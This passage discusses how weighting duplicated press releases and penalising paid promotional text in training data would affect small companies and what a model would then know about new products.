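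Small companies with true claims would lose influence as well. Copy weighting mostly reduces the advantage of a large budget. With $a$ at 0.5, a release with 400 copies counts ten times as much as one with four, instead of a hundred times. A penalty on paid text hurts small companies more, because a well-known brand also appears in news stories and independent reviews, while a new company may have little besides its own releases. A model trained this way might have almost no information about a good new product. If the only evidence is the company's own trial, answering that little is known would still be more accurate than calling the product proven.
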